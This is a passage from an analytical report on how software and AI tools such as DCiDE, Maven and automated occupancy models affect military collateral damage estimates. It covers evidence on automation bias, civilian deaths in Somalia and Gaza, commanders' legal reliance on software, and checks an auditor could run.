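| Nobody made an estimate | Mosul, 2017 | A quick estimate even in urgent cases |
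| Staff did not know civilians were there | Mosul, 2017 | Observation, local reports, a higher assumed density |
| The method excluded the danger | Hawija, 2015 | A separate analysis of secondary explosions |
| The weapon malfunctioned | 22 percent of McNeal's cases | More reliable weapons, or a wider margin |

In the Kabul strike, US forces attacked a car because they believed the driver was helping the Islamic State's Afghan branch and carrying explosives. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. Even a perfect forecast of harm to bystanders would have left out the driver, because staff thought he was the target. A similar mistake about the target apparently led to the Minab school strike.

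The method does not cover some attacks. In October 2015, a US gunship killed 42 staff and patients at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The instruction the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued two months later exempts aircraft guns up to 105 millimeters, the type such gunships carry, from the method. More accurate effects radii for bombs would not have protected the hospital.

Mosul appears twice in the table because civilian harm from one strike can have several causes. Percentages that add up to 100, like McNeal's, require someone to choose a single cause for each incident. One investigator might assign Mosul to undetected civilians and another to secondary explosions, and the totals would change even though both agreed on what had happened. It would be more useful to record every cause and ask whether removing it would have changed the decision or the number of casualties.

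Hathaway and Khan argue that many of these errors are predictable and result from a failure to learn enough from past mistakes. If so, better records could also affect the legal judgment, because the proportionality rule concerns the harm that a reasonable person would expect. A commander with no reason to doubt an estimate of four casualties may reasonably rely on it, but one who knows that casualties in similar houses have averaged three times the estimate should expect about twelve.

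## Software and AI in collateral damage estimation

US analysts use software for the calculations described so far, though they could do them all with a map, a ruler and a set of tables. The main US tools apply the method to facts that people enter, such as the aimpoint and the type of bomb. The newer AI systems mostly find targets and organize information, and there is little public evidence that any of them supplies a number used in a US estimate.

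### DCiDE and DIEE

US Central Command told Defense Daily in 2021 that the estimation method is a deliberate process carried out by trained analysts, not "an algorithm or computer program". It said analysts may use tools such as DCiDE, the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool, but that these need direct input from analysts to produce an estimate. According to a 2019 Air Force document, however, the joint community had made DCiDE mandatory for analyzing collateral damage from bombs, missiles and similar weapons.

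In the rocket store example, the analyst would enter the aimpoint, the warhead and the fuze, and the software could find the effects radius and draw the hazard area. If the analyst mistook the nearby house for a shed, the result would be wrong even though the software drew the hazard area correctly. Central Command's description therefore seems fair for DCiDE, but it predates the newest AI tools.

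DCiDE now runs inside a larger program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE). The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) describes the sequence in *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, its report covering fiscal year 2025. Users locate and describe the target, choose a weapon with a tool that predicts the weapon's chance of destroying the target, and measure precise coordinates. They then estimate collateral damage with DCiDE, produce the graphics and send them to the right databases.

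During that year, the developers updated DCiDE to match version E of the instruction and began building the weaponeering tool into DIEE. They also planned to release the first parts of a cloud version in fiscal 2026.

Putting these steps in one program removes one source of error, because nobody has to retype coordinates. But if someone measures the wrong building, the same wrong coordinates can go into the weapon choice, the estimate and the graphics, so a reviewer can't confirm the location by checking that all three agree. DIEE also exchanges data with a newer intelligence database called MARS, which helps only if the MARS records are right.

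#### New data behind the radii

In 2015, the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that the danger from debris was one of the gaps in collateral damage estimation. The munitions specialists who supply the effects radii have been working on it. According to DOT&E, they exploded munitions buried in soil and beneath a two-story building, then used the measurements to improve the models behind DCiDE.

In fiscal 2023, the specialists also updated the radius tables and reduced their margins of error, according to DOT&E's earlier report of the same name. If a smaller margin shortens a radius from 100 meters to 95, a house 97 meters away is no longer in the hazard area. The new radius may well be more accurate, but the analyst may now stop before anyone estimates casualties at the house.

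It is not publicly known how well DCiDE predicts civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who has long argued for checking estimates against outcomes, told Defense Daily that "we don't really have an answer" on its effectiveness. The Pentagon has many of the records needed for such a check. In fiscal 2023, the munitions group automatically collected more than 90,000 "strike products" from three regional commands. DOT&E lists several uses for them, including training and checking the weaponeering tools, but not comparing casualty estimates with actual casualties.

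### What people still do

The table shows the division of work in the US system as far as public documents reveal it.

| Task | What software does | What a person does | Known use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the radius | Supplies it from approved data | Enters the weapon and fuze, receives the radius | None |
| Drawing the hazard area | Measures from the aimpoint or outline | Enters the aimpoint or outline, can check the drawing | None |
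| Finding buildings and people | Retrieves records and detects objects in images | Should check the records against recent images | Yes, mainly to find targets |
| Estimating occupancy | Supplies population data | Enters a density or an observed number | Tools that organize data about civilians |
| Proposing weapons | Predicts how likely a weapon is to work | Enters the options, chooses one | Planned for some of the predictions |
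| Drafting assessments | Produces graphics and summaries | Should check them before use | A prototype assistant |

In budget documents from March 2024, the Department of Defense (2024) planned to use machine learning to look up the probability that a weapon will destroy its target, and to assess damage after strikes. It did not mention machine learning in its plans for the effects radius tables. But software that predicts a weapon's success can still change the collateral damage estimate indirectly, because if it predicts that a small bomb will probably fail, the weaponeer may choose a larger one with a larger radius.

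AI has also directly recommended which weapons to use, at least in exercises. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that the command had tried a system that recommended weapons and plans of attack, and that it often did worse than people. That result is too old to show what current systems can do.

Some of the most useful applications would address what the estimate leaves out. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes software that monitors the area around a target and alerts the crew when more people appear. It also suggests comparing the images used for an estimate with newer ones to detect changes, such as a new tent. A person would decide whether to hold fire. The danger is that a crew might treat the absence of an alert as proof that the area is empty, when the software may have missed someone.

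### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, the project uses computer vision to locate and identify targets in satellite images, video and radar data. Palantir's Maven Smart System shows this and other intelligence on one display.

By late 2026, Maven was central to US targeting. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article that draws on Reuters and The Washington Post, says the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March, a status meant to secure long-term funding. The article also says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Maven and Anthropic's Claude model processed classified intelligence, suggested coordinates and ranked targets. Palantir later faced the task of removing Anthropic's technology from the system.

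These are all ways of finding and prioritizing targets. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target, or only that staff viewed it on Maven's display. The figure of 13,500 therefore does not show how many targets AI chose or how many civilian casualties it estimated. Accounts of individual strikes conflict too. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says the school in Minab was on an AI-generated target list, but also cites officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

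The closest confirmed link between Maven and the collateral damage estimate is a map layer about civilians. The Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) says in its *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) that the center developed this "civilian environment layer" for Maven to support targeting, intelligence and planning. The center worked on it with several Army headquarters during exercises. An analyst could use such a layer to notice a school or learn that displaced families had moved into it. But the department does not describe Maven sending this information to DCiDE or filling in a Level 5 worksheet.

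#### When AI finds the target

A 2019 attack in Syria shows why finding a target and estimating collateral damage need separate scrutiny. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then ordered an attack on it. Barakat lost an arm in the attack, and his two friends died. He told NPR that the three of them were laborers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

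If Barakat's account is right, the target was misidentified, as in the 2021 Kabul strike, and better collateral damage software would not have helped. The software detected a vehicle, but someone still had to establish who was inside.

People outside the military can rarely tell whether AI was used in a strike. After a strike on February 2, 2024, killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, Central Command told Airwars there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". Yet Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes Moore as saying that the command had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". These statements can both be true, since a command may use AI for some strikes and not others, but outsiders can't check without a record for each strike.

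### Fewer civilian-protection staff and a new AI assistant

While the military was adopting Maven, the Pentagon was losing many of its specialists in protecting civilians, mostly in 2025. According to Department of War figures released in 2026, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that two defense officials said the number was the same in July 2026. Officials also said the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

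The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) examined the wider civilian-protection plan, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. Slow hiring and weak oversight had already caused delays when senior officials proposed that month to eliminate or sharply reduce the center. By the end of September, when the plan was due to finish, the department had not fully completed any objective. The defense secretary had announced no decision on the proposal by April 2026, but commands had already lost or reassigned staff.

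The cuts affected checks that matter for an estimate. The Army stopped funding instructors for "red teams", which challenge a plan's assumptions and can help catch a misidentified target. It also ended funding for a database of civilian harm, due to open in October 2025, that would have made it easier to learn whether earlier estimates were wrong. On the day the findings became public, the top US commander for the Iran war said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026).

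The Inspector General warned that the department might not be complying with a civilian-casualty policy that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy said reviews were under way but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff said the department's components were still meeting legal requirements. The fiscal 2027 budget request appears to remove all dedicated money for the program, according to Just Security, although in August the Pentagon was reportedly considering restoring some of it.

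#### A 97 percent time saving

By the end of September 2025, the shrinking center had developed an AI assistant to help military staff analyze information about civilians during operations. The developers added the center's reference material to AskSage, the Army's AI platform, and tested a version connected to Maven. The Department of War reports that civil affairs staff using the assistant in an exercise needed 97 percent less time to validate information about the civilian environment. Three Army corps then asked for improved versions.

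At that rate, a check that used to take 100 minutes would take three. The department does not say how long the work originally took or how often the assistant was wrong. Accuracy matters more than speed if an analyst later uses the information to estimate occupancy. If the assistant lists a school as empty at night but misses a report that 50 displaced people sleep there, the night estimate will leave them out.

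The assistant could also improve estimates by finding a report that a tired officer would have missed. The department describes it as a way to free staff for other tasks, and the published account does not show that it replaced the people who left. But fewer specialists remain to notice its mistakes.

### Did AI increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

In November 2026, Airwars and the news site The Intercept published an analysis of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there. In Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the arrival date of December 2017 comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The analysis compares the two years before that date with the two years after, using strikes and civilian deaths that Airwars had recorded. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

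| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose more than threefold, but much of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

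Maven may have contributed to both. One of its aims was to find more targets, so it could have increased deaths by making more strikes possible, even if each strike was no more dangerous. Its early models were also unreliable. According to Manson, they detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 percent, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on drone footage from there.

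Other changes at about the same time could each have produced more strikes and more deaths without AI. Earlier in 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, and the administration loosened the near-certainty standard that had applied to strikes there. It also let more junior commanders approve strikes, and the military made greater use of private contractors. The Intercept (2025) earlier reported that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting rules, and did not mention Maven as a cause.

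Chance may also explain part of the difference. One in 7 of the earlier strikes is about nine, and 1 in 5 of the later ones is about 31. If the true risk of harming civilians had stayed the same, random variation would produce a gap at least that large roughly a quarter of the time. This simple test treats each strike as independent and assumes Airwars was equally likely to hear about civilian harm in both periods.

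The death counts are uncertain too. The two minimums add up to 104, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007. The new analysis may include weaker allegations that the longer-term estimate leaves out. US forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths in that period.

Shabibi's main finding is that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they can't rule out that deaths would have risen even more without Maven. Shabibi does not claim to have shown that Maven caused the increase, and writes that the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used AI that drawing significant conclusions about its role is "nigh impossible".

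In the comments Bot Mutiny quotes, a Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but did not address the change in casualties. The article contained no response from the Pentagon.

To separate AI's effect from the others, researchers would need to know which strikes Maven had aided. They could then compare strikes made with and without Maven after the rules changed, in similar places and against similar targets. Because Maven helps find targets, this comparison would not show whether DCiDE's estimates had improved or worsened.

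### Automated estimates and casualty limits in Gaza

The clearest reports of software estimating how many civilians are in a building come from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the software first estimated how many people had lived in a house before the war, using the size of the building and a list of residents. It then reduced that number by the share of people who had supposedly left the neighborhood. If half had left, a house with ten residents would count as having five.

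The officers said the military had watched houses to check these numbers in earlier operations but had stopped doing so to save time. The people planning a strike therefore received an occupancy estimate that nobody had checked against the house. One source told the magazine that the model "was not connected to reality".

The New York Times similarly reported in December 2024 that the military relied on a crude statistical model, based mainly on mobile phone use across a wider neighborhood, rather than on surveillance of the particular building.

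The method has one advantage over a prewar density table, which is that it accounts for people who have fled. But the average for a neighborhood can be right while the estimate for every house is wrong. Suppose ten houses each held one family of ten before the war, and five of the families leave. The software assigns five people to every house, which gives the correct total of 50, but each house holds either ten people or none. If relatives have moved in with one of the remaining families, that house may hold 20.

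Both outlets also reported preset limits on civilian casualties. +972's sources said that early in the war the military permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior Hamas operative, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. According to The New York Times, an order on October 7, 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts, the limit was sometimes five and rarely ten or more.

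The next day, another order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The US cut-off values had included no overall limit. Michael Schmitt, the legal scholar who had written about preset limits for autonomous weapons, told the newspaper that officers might treat the daily figure as a quota. The military removed the daily limit two days later.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and said its information systems were only tools for analysts. It said it assessed the expected military advantage and collateral damage of each strike individually, using a variety of methods and intelligence, and said it did not carry out strikes when the harm would be excessive. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after October 7 but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

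This response disputes that a fixed limit replaced the proportionality judgment, but it does not directly answer the claim that staff used neighborhood averages without checking individual houses. Many of the sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. But the two news organizations reported similar methods, which makes the account more credible. Human Rights Watch also warned in 2024 that Israel's digital tools relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates, as *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* notes.

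When an automated estimate is wrong, a strike can kill far more people than the casualty limit allows. Suppose 60 people lived in an apartment building before the war, and the military believes that 70 percent of the neighborhood has left. The software would estimate that 18 people remain in the building, so a strike expected to kill everyone inside would fall within a limit of 20. If nobody in that building had left, the strike could kill 60.

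The New York Times reported that the military halved the limit in November 2023 for low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat. An estimate of 18 would have put this strike over a limit of ten. But if the military then decided that 85 percent of the neighborhood had left, the estimate would fall to nine and the strike would again be within the limit, even if all 60 people were still at home.

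## Whether automating the estimate shifts judgment into software

In one sense, judgment shifts into software when a commander still personally approves every strike, but earlier choices about data, defaults or thresholds mostly determine the outcome. The software, or the people who set it up, may already have determined whom to count, how many people to expect in each building and which options to show the commander.

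Reviewers could test whether automation has shifted judgment into software by having 100 past strikes decided again in two ways. In one, a different but equally competent commander would use the same files. In the other, the original commander would return, with one of the software's defaults changed. If changing the commander altered three decisions and changing the default altered 30, the default mattered more than which commander approved the strikes.

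In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Pentagon policy does little to address this. The main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or gives commanders a ranked list of options, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

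### Five ways judgment could move

#### Defaults nobody sees

Measuring to the weakest building instead of the nearest can multiply an estimate several times over. An analyst who does this by hand is supposed to explain the choice to the commander. If a programmer makes that choice once in a settings file, every later estimate follows it, and the analyst may not know there was a choice.

Some defaults come from training data without anyone choosing them. Devitt (2022), a researcher at the University of Queensland, warns that if engineers spend most of their time labeling military targets and little labeling protected objects, the system will be poor at detecting protected objects. She also describes a Covid-19 model trained on scans of patients who were standing or lying down. The sickest patients were more often lying down, so the model learned to predict serious illness from posture. A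 model that estimates how many people are in a building could make a similar error if it learned that few phone signals mean few people, because a crowded house may have only one phone.

#### A precise number

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first figure one sees. Researchers often measure how far advice moves a person's estimate with a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

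If an officer expects 20 casualties, the software estimates 10, and the officer gives the two figures equal weight (w = 0.5), the officer ends up at 15. That may be sensible, since the average of two independent and equally good estimates is usually better than either. Averaging does harm when the officer gives a bad figure as much weight as a good one. A commander who sees the software's figure first may adopt it without ever forming an independent estimate.

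#### Less time for each decision

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but that AI could cut work that once took hours or days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him and describes an earlier Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003.

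Whether this speed helps civilians depends on what the staff do with the time they save. A commander with five hours and ten proposed strikes can spend half an hour on each. If the software produces 300 proposals and the commander tries to review them all in the same five hours, each gets one minute.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes another effect that does not depend on mistakes. The law allows forces to attack lawful targets but does not require them to, and armies often hold back because they lack the capacity to attack everything. A traditional process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Forces might then cause far more destruction, even if every strike is lawful, because nobody has to ask which targets are worth the effort. Shereshevsky presents this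 as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would hold back much more without the software.

#### Searching until the count is low enough

Software can compare far more weapons, aimpoints and times than an analyst can, which should help staff find less harmful ways to attack. The search becomes dangerous if it ends as soon as an estimate falls within a limit, because the low estimate may come from a bad population figure rather than a safer attack.

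Suppose the orders for an operation let a commander approve strikes with up to five expected casualties, and the software produces these invented results:

| Option | Estimated casualties | Source of the population figure | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger bomb, day | 14 | Drone observation this week | 11–17 |
| Smaller bomb, day | 9 | Drone observation this week | 7–11 |
| Smaller bomb, early evening | 7 | Report from local troops last month | 4–12 |
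| Smaller bomb, night | 4 | Prewar census, reduced for people assumed to have left | 0–30 |

Only the night attack is within the limit, so the software recommends it. It may be the safest option, but its casualty estimate relies on the least reliable population figure, and it could cause more casualties than any other option. A commander who sees only "4 casualties, within limit" has no way to know this.

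Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that this is a general problem. People who choose the option with the best estimate should expect the result to be worse than the estimate, even if the estimates are right on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too favorable.

The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose every option would cause eight casualties, and the estimates vary around eight with a standard deviation of three, so that about two-thirds fall between five and eleven. A single estimate then has about a 16 percent chance of being five or lower. If the software tries ten options with independent errors, the chance that at least one estimate is five or lower is about 82 percent. The lowest of the ten estimates would average 3.4, less than half the true figure.

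The effect is weaker if all the options use the same population figure, because an error in that figure then affects them all in the same direction. Analysts who compare attacks by hand face the same problem, but they try fewer options. A simple safeguard is to recheck the population figure for the top-ranked option, using new information, before the commander sees that option.

#### One score for military value and civilian harm

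Military planners have long used mathematical models to match weapons to targets. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) describes the usual approach, which gives each target a value and looks for the allocation with the greatest expected damage. Some versions also take account of what the weapons cost. A programmer could treat civilian casualties as one more cost:

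score = target value × chance of success − weight × expected casualties

Suppose a strike's score is its target value times its chance of success, minus its expected casualties times a weight. Strike A has a target value of 100, an 80 percent chance of success and eight expected casualties. Strike B has a target value of 40, a 90 percent chance of success and one expected casualty. With a weight of 2, A scores 64 and B scores 34. With a weight of 10, A scores zero and B scores 26. B scores higher than A once the weight exceeds about 6.3.

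That weight expresses how much military value would justify one casualty, a question on which officers and academics disagreed widely in the 2020 experiment by De Wijze and colleagues. A commander who sees only the ranking cannot tell what weight the programmer chose. A ranked list also always has a top entry, even if every strike on it would be excessive. If the screen showed target value and expected casualties in separate columns, the commander would still have to weigh one against the other.

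### What people do with a machine's advice

Software has less influence if people question its output. Psychologists study both the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, called automation bias, and the opposite tendency to reject it despite good reason to rely on it, called algorithm aversion.

#### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They completed five practice rounds and then ten test rounds. In most test rounds, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described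 the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

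In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9 percent. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

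Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. This is how a careful officer should behave, but the study cannot show that military training was the cause. The cadets were already much better at the task, averaging 77 percent in the practice rounds against 52 percent for the public, although the researchers adjusted for this in one analysis. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

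Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and treat this as a sign of algorithm aversion. Judging by the number of trials, this figure appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it, so it is weak evidence that cadets distrust AI.

#### Approving simulated strikes

The study closest to a real strike decision is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when the AI did, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed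 information removed the difference. Shereshevsky writes that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. But the experiment compared trust in two sources and did not test whether people notice an error in a casualty estimate. The participants' extra caution also depended on seeing a high figure for collateral damage, so a commander would not have that reason for caution if the software wrongly estimated 2 casualties instead of 40.

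*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, suggests another reason distrust of AI may not protect against a bad estimate. Participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". A commander with the same attitude would reject a machine's opinion on whether ten casualties are excessive, but might accept its estimate of ten without question.

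#### When people cannot check the answer

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants had to identify people in ambiguous images as enemy fighters or civilians and decide whether to kill them. When a robot adviser disagreed at random, they often reversed their choices. The West Point cadets may have deferred less partly because they could look again at the airplane's tail and see that the advice was wrong. A commander given an estimate of how many people are inside a building can seldom look inside to check.

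Some experiments suggest the opposite. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes a series that tested how AI that labels what appears on a screen affects participants' choices about whether to shoot. Discussing realistic simulations of this kind, the Centre concludes that people may not always take account of such a tool's output. That could also lead to deaths, for instance if a soldier ignored a label that correctly identified a civilian.

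#### Estimating a number

Most of these studies involve a choice between two answers, while a collateral damage estimate is a number. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half the images. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

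The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier figure and 0.44 to the AI's. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts still moved toward the AI's figure when it was poor, but by less. Those with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

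The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for a certain genetic test. This resembles comparing a casualty estimate with a limit. In 67 cases, an expert moved an estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI, and in 38 of them, about 7 percent of all assisted estimates, the expert had been right the first time. Advice can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still cause mistakes near a threshold. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, but it raised their average error from 19 percentage points to 28.

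#### How far this applies to real strikes

None of these studies measured what commanders do with a Level 5 estimate in a real operation. The cadets and pathologists worked alone for a short time, whereas a commander has a staff, a lawyer and responsibility for the people who may die. Those differences could make a commander more careful, but a large staff could also lead each member to assume that someone else has checked the figure.

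Long experience with accurate software may increase the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 sound estimates has little reason to doubt the next one, and short experiments cannot reproduce that experience.

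The West Point study also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Errors of omission may matter more for collateral damage, because the software may leave a school off the map.

In real accidents, crews have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot air defense missile's identification and tracking systems and crews' habit of relying on automatic settings contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues give the opposite example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

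### The case for automating the estimate

Manual estimates contain the same value choices as automated ones, such as the acceptable level of risk and the exclusion of passers-by. Tired analysts also make choices that nobody records. Automating the estimate therefore does not replace a neutral process with a biased one.

Software can make those choices more consistent. If ten analysts decide for themselves when to measure to the weakest building, two similar neighborhoods may get very different estimates. A program can apply one written rule to both. If reviewers later find that the rule underestimates casualties, one correction will change every future estimate, whereas retraining hundreds of analysts could take years. But a bad rule also affects every estimate, while different analysts' mistakes may partly cancel out across many strikes.

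A program can also use newer information. If it detects tents in a schoolyard, it could raise the population figure before the analyst begins. It might calculate an estimate for each hour instead of one for day and one for night, and switch to the holiday figure when schools close.

Software could show uncertainty that the 2015 worksheet does not. In the command post example, an analyst in a hurry may report only the daytime total of 10. A program could also calculate the totals with the school closed or with its wall slightly closer to the aimpoint, and show the commander that the wall's position matters more than whether the school is open. Staff would then know to check the wall's position first.

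Better records may be the greatest advantage of automation. A program can save the images, population figures and settings behind each estimate, and every option it rejected. Investigators could then see what the commander saw, and analysts could compare old estimates with actual casualties. A manual estimate may leave reviewers only a worksheet and the memories of people who have since changed jobs.

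Finally, automation can leave more time for the decisions that people ought to make. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that, in a perfect world, software would handle technical details so that people could spend more time on matters such as compliance with the law of war. For example, a commander who does not have to check the floor area calculation can spend more time considering whether the target is worth ten lives.

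This is a strong case for well-designed software, but the benefits are not automatic. A program that can show a range may still display only one number, and a command may use the time saved to approve more strikes. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* accepts that AI can support judgment, but warns that judgment risks becoming a matter of procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

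### May a commander rely on the software?

No commander can personally check every wall and population figure, and the law does not require it. In the High Command trial of 1948, American judges at Nuremberg accepted that a senior commander may assume responsible subordinates will carry out the details of their work lawfully. They also held that a commander could be guilty of criminal neglect for failing to supervise subordinates properly. Supporters of automation can argue that an estimate prepared by a trained analyst using approved software is staff work like any other.

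An article in JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, makes a related argument about the Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends targets. It says that the legal standard is that of a reasonable human military commander, and that such systems support human judgment without replacing it.

A commander may rely on staff only when that reliance is reasonable. A commander who knows that the software uses prewar population figures in a city full of displaced families cannot treat its estimate as current. It would also be hard to defend relying on a program after repeated warnings that its data were wrong. A display that reads "proportionate: yes" would not settle the legal question, because that judgment belongs to the commander.

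A commander who asks an analyst where a figure came from may learn that the analyst guessed the number of floors. When software produces the figure, the commander can find such a guess only if the designers made the program record it. If neither the analyst nor the commander can find out how the program reached its figure, it is hard to say that they made reasonable use of the available information.

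JUSTICE acknowledges that generating targets rapidly could also fall short of the duty to take all feasible precautions if it leaves no room for meaningful human judgment. It replies that Israeli procedures include steps to confirm that each target is military and to minimize collateral damage. That reply holds only if officers have enough time to carry out those steps.

Devitt worries about who takes the blame afterward. She argues that people are not morally to blame when they act on poor information, unless they kept themselves from being better informed. Yet she expects the public to punish the operator, while those who built and maintained the system face little accountability. A commander could then honestly say that the estimate was low, an analyst could say that the software produced it, and nobody would have to defend the default that caused the error.

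### What an auditor could check

An auditor can look for a shift of judgment without deciding whether any particular strike was proportionate.

| Check | Evidence to request | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Visible assumptions | The defaults behind each estimate, as the commander saw them | Staff cannot say which defaults the software used |
| Ranges | The low and high estimates, and the fact that most affects them | The commander saw only one number |
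| Rejection rates | How often people refused or changed a recommendation | Almost no changes, even for weak recommendations |
| Time per decision | When the commander opened the file and when the strike was approved | The time falls sharply as the number of targets rises |
| Planted errors | How many deliberate mistakes reviewers caught in exercises | Reviewers miss obvious mistakes |
| A named person | Who chose each default, and who can change it | Responsibility belongs to a department or a contractor |

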